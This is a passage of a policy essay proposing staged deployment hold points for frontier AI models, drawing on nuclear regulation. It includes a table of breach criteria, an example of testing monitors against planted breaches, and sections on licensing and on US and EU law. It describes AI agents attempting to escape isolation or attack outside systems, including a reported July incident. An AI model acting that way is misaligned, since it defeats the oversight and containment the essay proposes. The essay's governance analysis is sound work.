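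A hold point could require a written report that puts each forecast next to its result. The NRC reviews in advance how a plant will notify the people responsible when a test misses its criteria, and it expects a report on the results afterwards. Some European rules already require AI companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Publishing a list of successful attacks on a model would help attackers in a way that publishing a failed valve test at a reactor would not, so the company could give those details to the regulator and publish them once it has fixed the weakness.

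### One model in four stages

The table gives illustrative numbers for a hypothetical model that writes and runs code, works on long tasks and runs only on the company's own computers. A breach means that an agent leaves its isolated environment or attacks a system outside its task.

| | Stage 1: staff | Stage 2: partners | Stage 3: partners with more tools | Stage 4: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
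| Users | 500 employees | 5,000 people at vetted organisations | The same 5,000 | 50,000, then 500,000, then 5 million |
| Tools | Code in isolation, no internet, up to one hour | Same as Stage 1 | Approved websites, up to eight hours | Same as Stage 3 |
| Safeguards | Isolation; a monitor on every run | Also refusals, classifiers and identity checks | Also limits on spending and on which sites agents reach | Same, with more staff to review alerts |
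| Criteria | No attempted breach in 20,000 runs; monitor stops all 300 planted breaches | Hired attackers succeed in at most 10 of 1,000 tries; misuse attempts within a factor of three of the forecast | Attempted breaches at most double the forecast; monitor stops them all | At most 100 successful misuses every four weeks forecast for the next user limit; staff review alerts within 24 hours |
| Minimum duration | Four weeks | Four weeks | Four weeks | Four weeks at each user limit |
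| Who lifts the hold | Company's safety group | Regulator | Regulator | Company, ten working days after notifying the regulator |
| Rollback trigger | Any real breach: stop all runs | Any real breach, or misuse attempts above three times the forecast: return to staff only | Any real breach, or attempts above double the forecast: return to Stage 2 tools | More than 100 successful misuses in four weeks, or a known attack that staff can't block within 24 hours: return to the previous limit |

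Each new stage changes either the users or the tools, never both, so an unexpected result has fewer possible causes.

The company has to address some dangers before Stage 1. It can count cases of fraud and set a tolerable number, but even one successful biological attack would be too many, so it has to test beforehand what the model can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments for a model's safety into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference (relying on the judgement of other AI systems). The simplest is inability, which means that the model could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried. If the company can't show that, it has to rely mostly on control, which means that the safeguards would stop the model. Anderljung and colleagues would not deploy a model with severe risks that its developer cannot confidently reduce.

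Stage 1 produces about 20,000 runs if each employee starts two a day for 20 working days. If nobody sees an attempted breach, the rule of three puts the true rate below 1.5 in 10,000. That would still allow up to 30 attempts in the 200,000 runs of Stage 2, so the clean record is weak evidence by itself. The planted breaches provide stronger evidence. If the monitor stops all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of breaches, so the company can expect fewer than 0.3 breaches to get through in Stage 2. This relies on the large assumption that real breaches are no harder to spot than planted ones.

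Before Stage 3, the company raises the agents' time limit in steps, testing them at each step on tasks with no valid solution, the kind that many of OpenAI's agents faced in July. Suppose it runs 1,000 of these tasks at each limit, and the agents attempt a breach in 10 tasks at one hour, 20 at two hours and 40 at four. The count doubles each time the limit does, so the company expects about 80 at eight hours. If the count is 90, the company has roughly understood its model, but if it is 200, the company goes back to four hours and finds out why, even if the monitor stopped every attempt.

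The company can't learn from its partners how often the public will attempt misuse, so it has to measure this among its first 50,000 customers. Suppose they make 500 attempts in four weeks, of which 1 percent succeed. At the same rates, 500,000 users would produce 50 successes, which is within the limit of 100, but 5 million would produce 500. The company would have to stay at 500,000 users until its safeguards let through no more than 0.2 percent of attempts. To show this with 95 percent confidence, hired attackers would have to fail about 1,500 times in a row. The limit of 100 is a judgement about how much fraud or hacking is worth accepting for the model's benefits, so testing can't determine it.

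If cases of harm take 30 days on average to come to light, staff should count each case they know of on the last day of a stage as roughly three, to allow for those that have not yet surfaced.

Some would not allow the last stage. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. An agent that works for long periods with authority over outside systems is at level 3, which counts towards restricting it to vetted organisations. Companies already sell such agents widely, so the scheme would mean withdrawing products as well as limiting new ones. The public could instead receive the Stage 2 tools, which would be sensible if the Stage 3 results were borderline.

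### Three ways to lift a hold

| | Company alone | Notice to a regulator | Regulator's permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the results | Company | Company; the regulator may object | Regulator, using the company's evidence |
| If the regulator does nothing | Access widens | Access widens at once or after a set wait | Access stays as it is |
| Main weakness | The judges lose money by waiting | Silence can look like approval | The regulator may be slow or lack expertise |
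| Best suited to | Small steps that the company can reverse quickly | More users with the same tools, where earlier forecasts were accurate | New tools, the first public stage, published weights |

Companies mostly lift their own holds today. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision about deployment. The passage required them to share the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward, but not to get their agreement. In the example, the company decides alone only after Stage 1, because the partners will work in the same isolated environment and the company can cut them off quickly.

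A notice can take effect at once, as at Vogtle, or after a wait. American drug law long used a wait. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials. The length of the wait determines how much a regulator can check. Ten working days is enough to compare the number of attempts with a forecast but not to run new tests on a model. The regulator should also have to state whether it reviewed the evidence.

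A permit of the French kind is worth the delay when a mistake would be hard to undo. It also makes the regulator partly responsible for the outcome, which can make officials cautious about both harm and anything new. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes "release gate regulation", under which the regulator can approve, refuse, or ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This is closer to what happens after a failed reactor test, and it gives officials who have doubts an alternative to refusing.

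### Published proposals for licences and approvals

Anderljung and colleagues discussed two kinds of licence in 2023. A company would need a deployment licence before making a powerful model widely available, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. It might also need a development licence, because someone could steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally. They thought licences would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if weaker measures seemed inadequate. They also worried that early rules could lock in poor methods. The July attack, which involved an unreleased model, makes the case for a development licence much stronger.

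They also suggest something close to a hold with a minimum duration. If tests find no severe risk but leave real uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model carefully and avoid giving its weights to high-risk parties. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, these restrictions could end. The four stages above would take less than half that time.

*Certified Safe* proposes earlier holds. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would go through five phases, from the first ideas to use after deployment, and the regulator would have to approve the end of each. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. This would have put a hold before the kind of internal test that went wrong at OpenAI. But the phases don't divide deployment by number of users, so although the certificate can carry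 conditions, a model could still go from testers to the whole public at once.

The hardest part of any approval scheme is defining what counts as proof. *Certified Safe* lists developing a complete set of testable requirements among its main unsolved problems. *Taking control* would ban the largest training runs unless there is evidence that they are safe, but acknowledges that experts don't know how to show this. Taken literally, such a rule is close to a complete ban on those runs. Supporters may accept this because they think nobody should build what they can't show to be safe, while others will conclude that the standard is unreasonable.

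Stages are a compromise between these positions, because a company needs to prove less before each step. It is easier to show that 500 employees can safely use an isolated model for four weeks than to show that the model is safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly suggests that making developers prove safety could encourage them to release models in phases. The compromise works only if the early stages are contained. If a model could do catastrophic damage from inside the company, the company would need to provide the full proof of safety before Stage 1.

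Toh and Jain ask instead who should have a given ability in the long run. They would rate a system on its capability, autonomy, areas of use and safety record, and assign it to the highest of three tiers that any of these ratings indicates. If a company hasn't yet shown that its safeguards work, the system could go one tier higher until it does. This puts the burden of missing evidence on the company, and a regulator could use the same rule to choose a new model's starting stage.

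### Legal powers in late 2026

The European Commission has some of the strongest formal powers over AI developers. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act doesn't create hold points, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model or widen access to it.

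The United States had no federal AI law in mid-October 2026, and Congress was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A June executive order asks for about a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The access gives officials time to test a model but doesn't in itself let them block a release.

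Audit laws, such as those in California and Illinois, also differ from permits. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but the company normally doesn't have to wait for the auditor before widening access. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

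Several bills would go further.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026 | Require audits of leading AI companies twice a year; override state AI laws for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, House, summer 2026 | Let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Give AI companies a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws |
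| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe the June draft. Restrepo (2026) thinks the FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive national framework for advanced AI, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Stan (2026) reports on the Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

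Anthropic's draft is the most specific about when the government could act. CNA reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* compares these thresholds to those in California's law SB 53 and notes that the bill would regulate Anthropic, the company that wrote it.

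The draft would bar every other department from suspending a model. In June the government forced Anthropic's models offline through export controls, without first asking a judge, so the company has an interest in the change. There is also a good argument for it, since a judge would have to hear the evidence and give reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

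The draft's test would rarely stop a company from widening access in the ordinary way. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped control, but nothing made public suggests that it caused a billion dollars of damage. Under the draft, as under the Commission's powers, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, while at a hold point the company has to show that it's ready. A regulator needs both hold points and the power to act against dangerous models, because no set of stages will catch everything.

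A power to control AI deployment is hard to assess if nobody uses it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on this control, using records of intervention as well as laws. The United States has a record of intervening in June, although it used a law meant for exports.

### Objections to the design

**Companies update their models too often to repeat all four stages each time.** If every update restarted the stages, nobody would finish them, and companies might delay security fixes to avoid a retest. Reactor owners face a milder version of this problem when they refuel, and they repeat only the startup tests that the new fuel could affect.

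An AI company could sort updates by their effect. A new filter would need only automatic tests, while a model that had been trained further would go back to staff and partners for a short time. New tools would count as a new stage. The company should compare each version with the last one that passed the full programme, not with the one before it. Ten updates that each raise the rate of attempted breaches by 7 percent would together almost double it, though each increase would look harmless on its own. Outside testers also need to assess proposed changes quickly, and Anderljung and colleagues want review arrangements that let them do so.

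**Published weights.** Most of the scheme fails for models that anyone can download, because the company can no longer limit, monitor or withdraw them. Toh and Jain add that testing the original model gives little information about later altered copies. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large published model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

A company could treat publishing a model's weights as a separate last stage with its own criteria. Testers would remove the safety training, add the best available tools and measure what the model could then do. The company could publish only if the model adds little to what criminals can already get. Publication would let others adapt the model and run it themselves, as Hugging Face did after the July attack.

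If another company has already published an equally capable model, a hold mostly drives away the careful company's customers, although it still protects against accidents in that company's own products.

**Effects of delay.** In the example, the model needs at least 20 weeks to reach 5 million users. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview, so a model might be out of date before it finished the programme. If the new model would earn $100 million a month more than the old one, a 20-week delay would cost the developer up to about $460 million, far more than a reactor's operator loses at a hold. Users, including people who defend computer systems, would also wait longer for a better model.

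This is the strongest practical objection, though it has several partial answers. The company could run Stage 1 while it finished training, and customers would pay during the later stages. A successor with similar abilities could skip a stage if its test results closely matched its predecessor's. Most models do not need such a scheme, and Anderljung and colleagues would reserve strict measures for those that could cause large-scale harm. Even so, a company that followed the full programme alone would fall behind its rivals, so the same rules would have to apply to them.

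A regulator who can't judge the evidence may approve everything, and the company can then point to the permit when something goes wrong. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators normally have limited expertise and urge governments to build that expertise quickly. Even the NRC, with half a century of practice, is losing its most experienced staff. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

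If ten companies each put two models a year through the programme, and each model needed two permits, there would be 40 permit decisions a year. A small expert body could handle that, but a department that added AI to its other work could not. Anderljung and colleagues mention rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before joining a company they had regulated.

Outside evaluators could do much of the testing. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay them if the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, the regulator could assign the evaluator and bill the company. Until a regulator has enough staff, requiring companies to file notices and publish their forecasts and results is probably better than requiring permits that nobody can properly assess.

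Companies may relax hold point criteria as a launch date approaches, and governments may also relax them under pressure. A draft of the June order proposed 90 days of access before release, but the signed version cut this to 30 after industry objections, PPC Land reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

A sensible rule would let a company tighten a criterion at any time but loosen it only for the next model. If a limit is plainly wrong and the company needs to change it during a stage, someone outside the company should decide whether to allow the change. As with a reactor limit, that person should ask which step in the original reasoning was mistaken.

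None of this would stop a government from weakening its own rules, but a public record of every criterion, with the dates and reasons for each change, would make it hard to do so unnoticed.
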